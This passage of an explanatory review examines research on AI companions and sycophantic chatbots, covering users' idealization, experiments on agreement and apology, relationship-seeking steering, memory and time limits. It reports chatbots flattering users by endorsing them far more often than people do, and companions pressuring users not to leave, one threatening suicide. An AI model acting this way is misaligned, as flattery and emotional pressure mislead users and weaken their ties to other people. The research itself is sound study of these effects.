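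This kind of grief does not necessarily make people think less of their earlier companion. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees felt as if she were mourning someone who was still sitting in front of her. She kept what she called a dataset of love and memories on her own computer.

### How do users repair the impression?

Users can maintain an idealized view of their companion by blaming the developer for its faults. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* distinguished their companion from the company behind it, and attributed bad experiences to the company or to regulators. A Replika user whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed had nightmares for days after a role-play turned violent. She still gave her companion the benefit of the doubt, and said that hurtful remarks come from programming that Replikas don't control.

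The programming is sometimes to blame. When a company tightens its safety rules, the companion changes for reasons unrelated to the user. But the programming also produces the kind remarks. If the woman credits her companion with everything loving and blames the programming for everything hurtful, nothing it writes can lower her opinion of it. Happy couples similarly blame a partner's sharp words on a bad day. But a bad day is a real event that usually passes, and they can check the partner's character on better days.

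Other users make the failure part of the story, which Pang and colleagues call "glitch rationalization". One woman decided her AI partner was having a bad day when his memory was inconsistent. Another wrote a plot in which he had amnesia after a car crash, to avoid admitting that the chatbot had run out of room for the earlier conversation. She knew the real cause, so her story was not a false belief. It let her go on enjoying the character, but it took effort. A third interviewee said it takes energy to keep the bubble from popping.

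Users can also erase evidence that contradicts their idealized view of a companion. A 50-year-old woman was discussing unconditional love with her Replika and asked whether he shouldn't advise her to delete the app. He replied that he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. Heartbroken, she begged him to forgive her, then erased the conversation from his memory. Knox and colleagues speculated that people would use rollback to avoid conflict, and this user did something very similar.

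Soul's users made a different kind of repair, by reminding the AI boyfriend who they were, turning down his pet names and steering the conversation towards neutral topics. This kept the conversation going but did less to improve their opinion of him. Several lowered their expectations or began to treat him as a tool. One reason may be that Soul gives everyone the same character, while many of Pang and colleagues' interviewees had designed their own. This would fit the experiment described earlier, in which people who had customized an AI were more forgiving of its failures. But the difference could also come from recruitment, since Pang and colleagues interviewed only people whose relationships had survived.

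People who go back to a companion may not regain their old opinion of it. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, 13 of the 16 participants had experienced conflicts with their companion and seven had broken up with it, but five of those seven later returned. Those who explained why mostly mentioned loneliness. One man came back after about a year and said he would need his companions less if he had a more active social life. Another participant had once hoped her relationship would last forever. She was still using the chatbot, but she now called it a free therapy option and was trying to break away.

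## What does an agreeable AI do to people's view of those around them?

Some users say that an AI companion raised their standards for friends and partners, but many of them had turned to AI after a breakup or years of neglect, which may also explain the change. Randomized experiments avoid this problem. In 2026, two teams published such experiments, in which people discussed quarrels, decisions and habits from their own lives. Neither team used a companion app, so the results may not apply to companions.

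### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

People agree with each other too, so it matters how much more an AI agrees than a person would. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this by putting 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models. People had already answered these requests, mostly on Reddit. GPT-4o, one of the 11 models, then judged whether each answer endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

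Among answers that took an explicit position, the models endorsed the person 87% of the time on average, more than twice the human rate of 39%. The paper says the models' rate was 48% higher on average, and 49% higher across all its tests. These gaps are in percentage points, as the chart captions in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* make clear. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead describes a chatbot as 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user, which would put the models at about 58%. The 87% figure is the average of the rates listed for each model in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which range from 77% to 94%.

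These rates leave out answers with no explicit position, which made up about two thirds of the human answers and 57% to 86% of the models' answers, depending on the model. If we count every answer, people endorsed users 12% of the time and the models did so 25% of the time on average, about twice as often, based on the preprint's figures. Two of the 11 models endorsed users no more often than people did.

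Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the verdict was yes, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. One person had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park that had no bins. Forum users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

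A last set of 6,560 statements described potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of those on which they took an explicit position. The paper gives no human rate for these statements, but its overall figure of 49% seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. The comparison on ordinary requests for advice is therefore more useful. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may agree more or less often.

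### Does agreement make people less willing to apologize?

Suppose the woman who confides in her chatbot every evening shouts at her sister over the forgotten birthday, then asks the chatbot whether she was wrong. It tells her that her reaction was justified. Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either agreed with them or criticized them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

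People who received agreement felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 in the real ones. When people in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

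The comparison makes these effects hard to interpret. For the real conflicts, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups may therefore come from agreement hardening people's views or from criticism softening them. The researchers considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies as approval.

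Some of the agreement may also have been fair rather than sycophantic. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. The agreeable version was still realistic, in that GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often when the researchers gave them the same conversations without special instructions.

An agreeable chatbot might influence people by leaving the other person out of its replies. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the critical chatbot did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. In the woman's case, it might never mention the nephew in hospital. But Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, not about what they thought of the other person.

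Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an extra experiment with 1,099 people, who discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. One possible reason is that agreement changes how people judge themselves before it changes how they judge others. Another is that much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from their critical AI.

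The source of the agreement seems to matter less than its content. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all of them. Neither the label nor a friendly tone made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. A flattering reply from a friend might therefore affect the woman as much as one from a chatbot. If AI has a stronger effect overall, the most likely reason in these data is that it agrees more often.

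Anat Perry, a social psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that disagreement from friends is unpleasant but that people also learn from it. Unlike the chatbot, the woman's sister can tell her how the shouting felt.

### Do people think better of an AI that agrees with them?

Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated the agreeable AI's replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical AI's and were 13% more likely to say they would use the agreeable one again. In the live conversations, participants also rated it 9% higher on moral trust, which covers truthfulness, genuineness and integrity.

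This finding comes close to showing that agreeableness produces an idealized impression. The researchers fixed both chatbots' stances in advance, so neither based its verdict on the evidence. Neither deserved more credit for integrity, but participants gave more to the agreeable one. Part of the gap may come from participants marking down the critical chatbot, which condemned people over disputes that had two sides. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much.

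Many people don't seem to notice when an AI is simply taking their side. In the preprint, 7% of those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot described it in their own words as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. In the experiment with labelled replies, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective.

### What do people want from friends and get from a chatbot?

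Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that set out several perspectives without taking a side, so that they could separate the effects of agreement from those of criticism. Their five main experiments involved 3,075 people in the United States, and the first two were about support.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important it would be to get four kinds of support. About half were thinking of a conversation with someone close to them, and the rest were thinking of one with an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI and rated the support it gave. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d.

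| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Sycophantic AI rated above neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about what to do) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The two figures for informational support are small enough to be due to chance. Agreement didn't make the AI seem more informative, but it did make the AI seem better at the things people mainly want from friends and family.

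The second column compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that either gave as much support as a friend would. The higher ratings aren't clearly idealization either. The researchers had told the sycophantic AI to validate people, so participants who reported more validation were right. Higher ratings of care are harder to justify, because a chatbot that supports every user's view gives none of them much evidence that it cares.

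### Do conversations with people come to seem harder?

If an AI gives people what they usually seek from friends, talking to friends may start to seem like more work. In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to for advice on a problem, such as a friend, partner or relative. They discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots, then predicted how a conversation with the person they had named would go.

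People who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.27). Both differences were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. If the woman's chatbot has this effect, she may not ring her sister that evening.

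A d of 0.18 is small, and people were only imagining the conversation. A real one might have gone better than they expected.

Raised standards would explain the result, since people who are used to being understood effortlessly find ordinary explaining a chore. But Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest another explanation. If the chatbot has persuaded the woman that she was right to shout, she may correctly expect an argument with her sister. She would then expect the conversation to take more effort because her own position had hardened, not because she was comparing her sister with the chatbot.

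### What changed over three weeks?

In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,400 people and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views and offered counterarguments, or no AI. People with an AI were asked to have four conversations a week for three weeks, choosing from 16 topics, and 84% completed all 12 conversations. People without an AI only filled in surveys at the start and end.

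The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

| Measure | Result for the sycophantic group | d |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask people, not the AI, for advice | Lead of people over AI smaller by 0.37 of a point | 0.33 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51, against 5.70 | 0.26 |
| Lead of people over AI in making participants feel understood | 0.13 of a point, against 0.56 | 0.52 |
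| Time spent with others | No significant difference | −0.05 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.18 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.09 |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's own life | Slightly higher, but could be chance | 0.14 |

The effect size (d) for satisfaction is 0.26 in the current version of the paper, not the 0.20 quoted earlier. The effect is small by either figure, and the averages are the same. For weekly measures, the paper calculates d using the spread of people's averages over the whole study, which is usually narrower than the spread of single answers.

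By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to friends and family. The researchers attribute this mainly to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and feeling better afterwards, rather than to greater certainty. In separate analyses, these three accounted for 59%, 48% and 34% of the effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the three overlap. For example, someone who feels understood will probably also call the conversation helpful.

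People felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went on, and their ratings rose faster than the neutral group's. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so the AI started the twelfth with no more information about a participant than it had at the start of the first. Study Bot, the generic chatbot described earlier, could draw on logs of past sessions. Participants may have become better at explaining themselves, which would have improved the replies. But if they felt that the AI was getting to know them, they were overestimating how well it understood them.

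Participants who used the sycophantic AI spent about as much time with others as the comparison group did and, on average, felt about as well understood by the people around them, though the second result is less certain. With groups of around 340, an effect size of d = −0.18 would normally be statistically significant, but the paper reports a p-value of 0.295, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. One of the two numbers may be a misprint. If the d is right, the sycophantic AI may have made people feel slightly less understood by others.

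The results on self-image also differ from other research. Ibrahim and colleagues found only a hint that participants rated themselves above their own friends and relatives. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed topics such as gun control. Winning a political argument may raise people's view of their own intelligence more than receiving sympathy over a personal problem does.

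### How did the challenging AI and no AI compare?

The challenging AI got lower ratings than the sycophantic one on everything participants rated after each conversation. Its users felt less understood, found it less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to follow its advice. They also felt less certain of their views than the sycophantic AI's users, who were about as certain as the neutral AI's users. This suggests that challenge lowered people's certainty more than agreement raised it, which is another reason to doubt that agreement caused all of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

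Even so, emotional well-being did not differ between the three AI groups. People who used any of the chatbots may have fared slightly better than those who used none, but the researchers call that evidence only suggestive. The group without AI had no substitute task, so any benefit could have come from thinking about a personal problem four times a week, and keeping a diary might have the same effect.

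For satisfaction with social life, the main article reports only the comparison between the sycophantic and neutral groups. That comparison can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it. The neutral AI might, for example, have helped people get on with their relatives by setting out several sides of a family quarrel. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether the neutral group was also more satisfied than people who had used no AI.

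### Why might satisfaction fall?

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the reason with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect happens through an intermediate step. Suppose a new bus route makes its riders happier than other commuters. If the difference mostly disappears when we compare riders with other commuters whose journeys take equally long, shorter journeys probably explain it.

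The intermediate step in the analysis was the gap between how well people felt understood by others and how well they felt understood by the AI. People felt better understood by others, by 0.56 of a point in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction, or 41%, and the rest was small enough to be chance. How well people felt understood by the AI did not explain the difference in satisfaction by itself.

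This pattern fits raised standards better than an idealized impression of the AI. If a high opinion of the chatbot were enough to spoil the woman's social life, it would do so whatever she thought of her sister. In the analysis, the effect depended on how close the chatbot came, in her opinion, to the people she knew. Someone could think very highly of an AI and remain content with friends they still rated well above it.

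However, the analysis has a weakness. The gap depends partly on how well people feel their friends understand them. Someone who feels poorly understood by friends will have a smaller gap and will probably also be less satisfied with their social life, even if they never compare their friends with a chatbot. The paper's figures imply the following calculation:

0.43 (narrowing of the gap) × 0.18 (satisfaction per point of gap) ≈ 0.08

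People were randomly assigned, so the AI very probably caused the 0.43. The 0.18 is a correlation across people, and it could come entirely from how they feel about their friends. The calculation would then give 0.08 even if nobody had compared their friends with the AI. A better test would check whether, among people who feel equally well understood by their friends, those who feel better understood by the AI are less satisfied. If they were, comparison would be a much more convincing explanation.

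The difference between the randomized groups is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis. Random assignment should have given both groups equally good friends, and both groups spent similar amounts of time with them, yet one group was less satisfied, as we would expect if its standards had risen.

But the relationships themselves may also have changed. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice than the other chatbots, with less concern for other people, and participants were more inclined to act on it. If the woman took such advice and refused to help her sister, their next conversation might be less pleasant. She would then be accurately reporting a worse relationship rather than holding her sister to a higher standard. To separate these explanations, researchers could also ask the friends and relatives about the relationship.

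### Would people choose a less agreeable AI?

In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three kinds of AI, labelled Model A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. The result did not depend on what people had discussed or which AI they tried first.

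People who chose the agreeable AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and they called it the easiest to talk to more often than those who chose the challenging AI did. They were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. People who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where each person used only one chatbot, the agreeable chatbot was called objective about as often as the critical one. Trying several side by side may help people notice what each is doing, but most still wanted the agreeable one.

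Three exchanges may be too few for people to see the value of an adviser that challenges them. Over 45% of participants preferred one of the less agreeable versions, so the result shows that many people, but not all, would choose agreement if a company offered them several styles.

The neutral AI may also have been less appealing for a reason unrelated to opinions. The researchers made it neutral by having a model write a reply and then removing any validating or affirming language in a second pass. All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but the second pass may also have removed some justified agreement and ordinary kindness. They define sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whether or not the affirmation is warranted. Warmth or fair agreement could therefore explain some of the effects in all these comparisons.

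### Do the results apply to AI companions?

Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to collect but not to use as a main test. Of the four main outcomes in the three-week experiment, only the inclination to seek advice from AI clearly changed. The difference in satisfaction remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but one small exploratory result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

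The effects were probably larger than they would be in everyday conversation, because the researchers chose situations in which people had done or were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval can do the most harm in such situations. Someone who mainly talks to a companion about films or their day at work gives it fewer chances to take sides against a friend.

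Other features of the study could make its effects smaller than a companion's. All the chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, with no companion persona and no memory of earlier conversations. Twelve conversations in three weeks is also far less contact than many companion users have. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model. But more contact gives a chatbot more chances to make mistakes, and Soul's users liked their AI boyfriend less when he forgot them.

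The experiments also used paid volunteers, who talked to whichever AI the researchers gave them, whereas companion users choose theirs and can leave. The effects were no stronger among participants with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, which is some reason to think the effects don't depend on a person being isolated or already fond of chatbots. This is weaker evidence about people who consider a chatbot their partner, because they may judge human partners against it in ways that a volunteer asking for advice would not.

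## What do constant availability and memory add?

Long-distance couples who communicate less tend to idealize each other more. An AI companion is available at any hour, so we might expect people to see it more accurately the more they talk to it.

But contact corrects an impression only if it reveals something new, as Marcus's bad moods would to Hannah. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues point out in *Technological folie à deux* (2026) that talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and involves no negotiation over another person's needs. A hundred evenings with a chatbot may therefore reveal little that the first didn't. Over that time, though, the chatbot could repeat itself, forget something or miss the point, and its charm could wear off even if it made no mistakes.

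Availability would also let a feedback loop run faster. In the earlier example, the woman's impression began 1 point too favourable. If each exchange adds half of what the last one added, the excess grows towards 2 points, and three exchanges take it most of the way:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875

Someone who has one exchange with an AI companion each evening over-idealizes it within three days. Someone who writes to a pen friend once a week would take three weeks to over-idealize the friend to the same degree. In this simple model, constant availability makes an idealized impression form sooner but doesn't make it stronger. It could also make the impression stronger if the days between letters would otherwise give people time for second thoughts.

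### Does the appeal fade with repeated use?

The best evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

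The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average lead of relationship-seeking AI | How ratings changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | 7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) | The lead stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking AI |
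| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

People found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging with each session, and they grew to like the colder ones more. They also felt less understood as the weeks went on, as we would expect if their first impressions had been too generous and they then corrected them. Boredom could produce the same ratings, though.

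Attachment followed a different course, with people becoming sadder about ending their conversations even as they felt less understood. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About one more person fitted this description for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Someone can miss an AI companion without idealizing it.

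Over-attribution also seems to persist with repeated use. At the end of the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, and 11 points more inclined to say it seems conscious. In a separate study where people had only one conversation, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on the belief that AI is really conscious. Daily contact may therefore make a friendly AI less exciting but easier to see as a conscious being.

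The differences between versions are causal because participants were randomly assigned to a version. The changes over time are less certain, since everyone took part over the same period and other events during it could have affected them. Kirk and colleagues also found that people had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI after a month as after one conversation. But they did not randomly assign people to the month or the single conversation, so that comparison isn't causal.

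On a scale of relationship-seeking from −1 to +1, people generally preferred a version at +0.5 to one at +1, whose displays of emotion may have seemed excessive. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, fairly close to the most appealing setting.

These results differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants came to feel slightly more understood by a sycophantic AI over three weeks. One possible reason is that agreement keeps its appeal longer than friendliness. Kirk and colleagues varied how much the AI acted like a friend, while Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much it took the user's side. But the two teams also used different models and topics, and neither varied both kinds of behaviour in one experiment.

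### Do heavier users fare worse?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. These assignments had no significant effects on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

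People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but this can't establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. A breakup during the month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

An early version of the paper reported that voice reduced loneliness compared with text, after adjustment for time spent. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Among people who spent six minutes a day, the voice users were therefore typical, but the text users were unusually keen. Adjusting for time in this way can undo the benefit of randomization, because it no longer compares groups that chance had made alike.

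The range of use was also narrow. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Evidence on longer use comes from surveys of people who already had companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use them this way.

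The study also reports that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. These two results mean different things, as the slopes in the researchers' models show:

| Association with well-being | Other users | Companionship users |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |
| More self-disclosure | 0.08 | 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 |

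Companionship users who used chatbots more intensively did not report noticeably lower well-being than those who used them less. Among everyone else, intensive use went with higher well-being, so the gap between the two groups widened as use intensified. Companionship users who confided more in the chatbot did report lower well-being. Both patterns appeared when the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose, which was companionship for only 12% of them. Neither was significant when they grouped people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

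The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests causation, but the survey can't establish it. Unhappy people may simply have more to confide. In the chat logs that 237 participants donated, distress was the most common subject of highly personal disclosures, and 18% of those disclosures concerned suicidal thoughts.

For *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were using them more for companionship and confiding in them more by the end. Heavier social use at the end was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was in turn associated with lower well-being.

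The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between sustained use and lower well-being, but their estimates suggest that it explains less than a third of the link. For intensity of use, about −0.02 of the association runs through in-person contact and −0.06 does not. The larger part was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero. The survey also measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same follow-up, so people may have turned to a companion because they were already seeing less of others.

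Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot companionship, and that companionship to more loneliness. A randomized experiment would be better evidence, and Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, cite one by Jiang and others in which, for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people.

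Well-being does not measure idealization, since a lonely person can still see their chatbot accurately. But spending less time with people can contribute to raised standards for them. If the woman in the example sees her sister less often, she has fewer reminders of what her sister does better than a chatbot.

### Does it matter whether the companion remembers?

Users often say that a companion's memory makes them feel understood, and that its forgetting hurts. The experiments suggest that memory matters less than these reports imply. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's AI received a profile based on a long questionnaire each person had filled in beforehand. The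 third group's AI received no information about them.

People rated both informed versions as considerably more personalized but felt no closer to them than to the third. Closeness rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. People also said that their conversations were becoming deeper and more intimate, again with no significant difference between the groups. Most of the apparent growth in the relationship therefore came with repeated conversation, whether or not the AI could remember any of it.

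The chat logs told a slightly different story. The researchers counted how many pieces of personal information people revealed, and the count rose faster with the AI that had a memory:

without memory: 0.156 more per day

with memory: 0.156 + 0.096 = 0.252 more per day

By the fifth day, this adds up to 0.4 more disclosures per conversation, compared with an average of about three. The analysis was exploratory, and the overall difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, people were telling the AI more without feeling that they had become more open. This may matter more for privacy than for idealization.

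Akbulut and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would be asking others for advice. At the end of the five days, people whose AI had a profile of them from a questionnaire were more comfortable consulting human experts than people whose AI had no information about them. The result for friends was similar but less certain. The researchers suggest that an AI given a profile feels more like a machine than one that draws on earlier conversations, and so is harder to mistake for a friend. This explanation is a guess, but it raises the possibility that how a companion gets its information about a user matters more than how much it has.

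Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the AI had memory, over four weeks. Memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the AI, but it made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points out of 100) and as more conscious (by 4.5 points). Relationship-seeking behavior alone made an AI seem to know people. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalized than those with relationship-avoiding versions. People can apparently mistake warmth for memory, which is a clear case of over-attribution.

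The interviews and the trials do not necessarily conflict. Nobody in the trials had months of shared history to lose, so a failure of the AI's memory may damage an idealized impression more than the memory helps to build one.

Memory can also make a companion more honest. In the forgotten-birthday example, the chatbot could question the woman's conclusion only if it remembered that her nephew was in hospital. A companion that remembered her complaints but not his hospital stay would flatter her more convincingly than one that remembered both.

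### What happens when users try to leave?

A companion that is always available can also ask for attention. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. The study appears to draw on the same interviews as *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, so it is not independent evidence, but it focuses on how the companions behaved.

Many of the companions kept the conversation going by ending their messages with a question. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who no longer needed her Replika after an exam decided to delete the app, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again several years later for the study, it said it had missed her. The possessive companion described earlier threatened to kill itself if its user left.

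Such behaviour can encourage users to over-attribute feelings to a companion. One woman's companion repeatedly asked her whether she really loved it. She came to think it might need company more than she did, because it could feel alive only while they were talking. If a companion seems to suffer when its user leaves, staying seems kind, and the user has a reason to keep believing that it suffers.

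Clinging can also spoil the impression. The suicide threat left the woman who received it afraid to try another AI relationship. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users leave, match the user's level of intimacy and stop ending every message with a question. These changes are worth making just to remove a form of pressure. But because people find a gracious partner more attractive than a sulky one, the changes might lead users to think even more highly of the companion.

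An AI can let people go without being cold. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other four versions.

### Would time limits and reminders help?

Message caps, prompts to take a break and notices that the companion is an AI are forms of friction that limit how long people talk without changing what the companion tells them.

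California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, requires a company to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services that set a shorter interval of two hours and applied it to adults as well. The draft also barred emotional companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave.

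Most conversations would end before either reminder appeared. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular companion users in which more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour, and only 15% logged on every day. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* reports similar use among the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' first survey, whose average answer about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes". The reminders would reach only the heaviest users, which may be the intention, but an idealized impression can form in much shorter conversations.

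A notice that the companion is an AI also repeats what most users already know. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study sent his companion photographs of the bad food at work, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said that both of them knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". The beliefs that need correcting are more specific, such as the belief that a companion would tell users if they were being unfair. Reminding users that the companion has heard only their side of a quarrel would address that belief more directly than reminding them that it is software.

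None of the three trials tested break reminders or compared capped with unlimited use. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study talked with the AI for only five to ten minutes a day, much less than any likely legal limit, and the relationship-seeking versions still made them more attached. A short daily limit would therefore not necessarily prevent attachment, although longer conversations might have had a larger effect.

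Companies can also use limits for their own benefit. One woman's companion app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. When her AI boyfriend quarrelled with her and blocked her, she used them up trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. A cap like this interrupts her when she most wants to continue, which lets the company profit from the quarrel.

Time limits might even preserve an idealized impression. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the lead of the relationship-seeking versions in how engaging people found them shrank by about 0.36 of a point per session. If this depends on the number of conversations and not on the passing of time, someone who had talked to the AI ten times instead of twenty would still see most of the original lead:

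11 − 9 × 0.36 ≈ 8 points, compared with about 4 after twenty sessions

This resembles the long-distance couple who save their weekly call for pleasant subjects. A limit could still help the woman in the example if she spent the free evening with her sister, but it might harm her if she spent the evening looking forward to her next conversation with the chatbot.

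## Would an AI that disagrees reduce idealization?

Disagreement makes a chatbot's replies less flattering, whereas a time limit only shortens the conversation. If the woman in the example sometimes read in those replies that her sister had a point, she might come to see both her sister and the chatbot more accurately.

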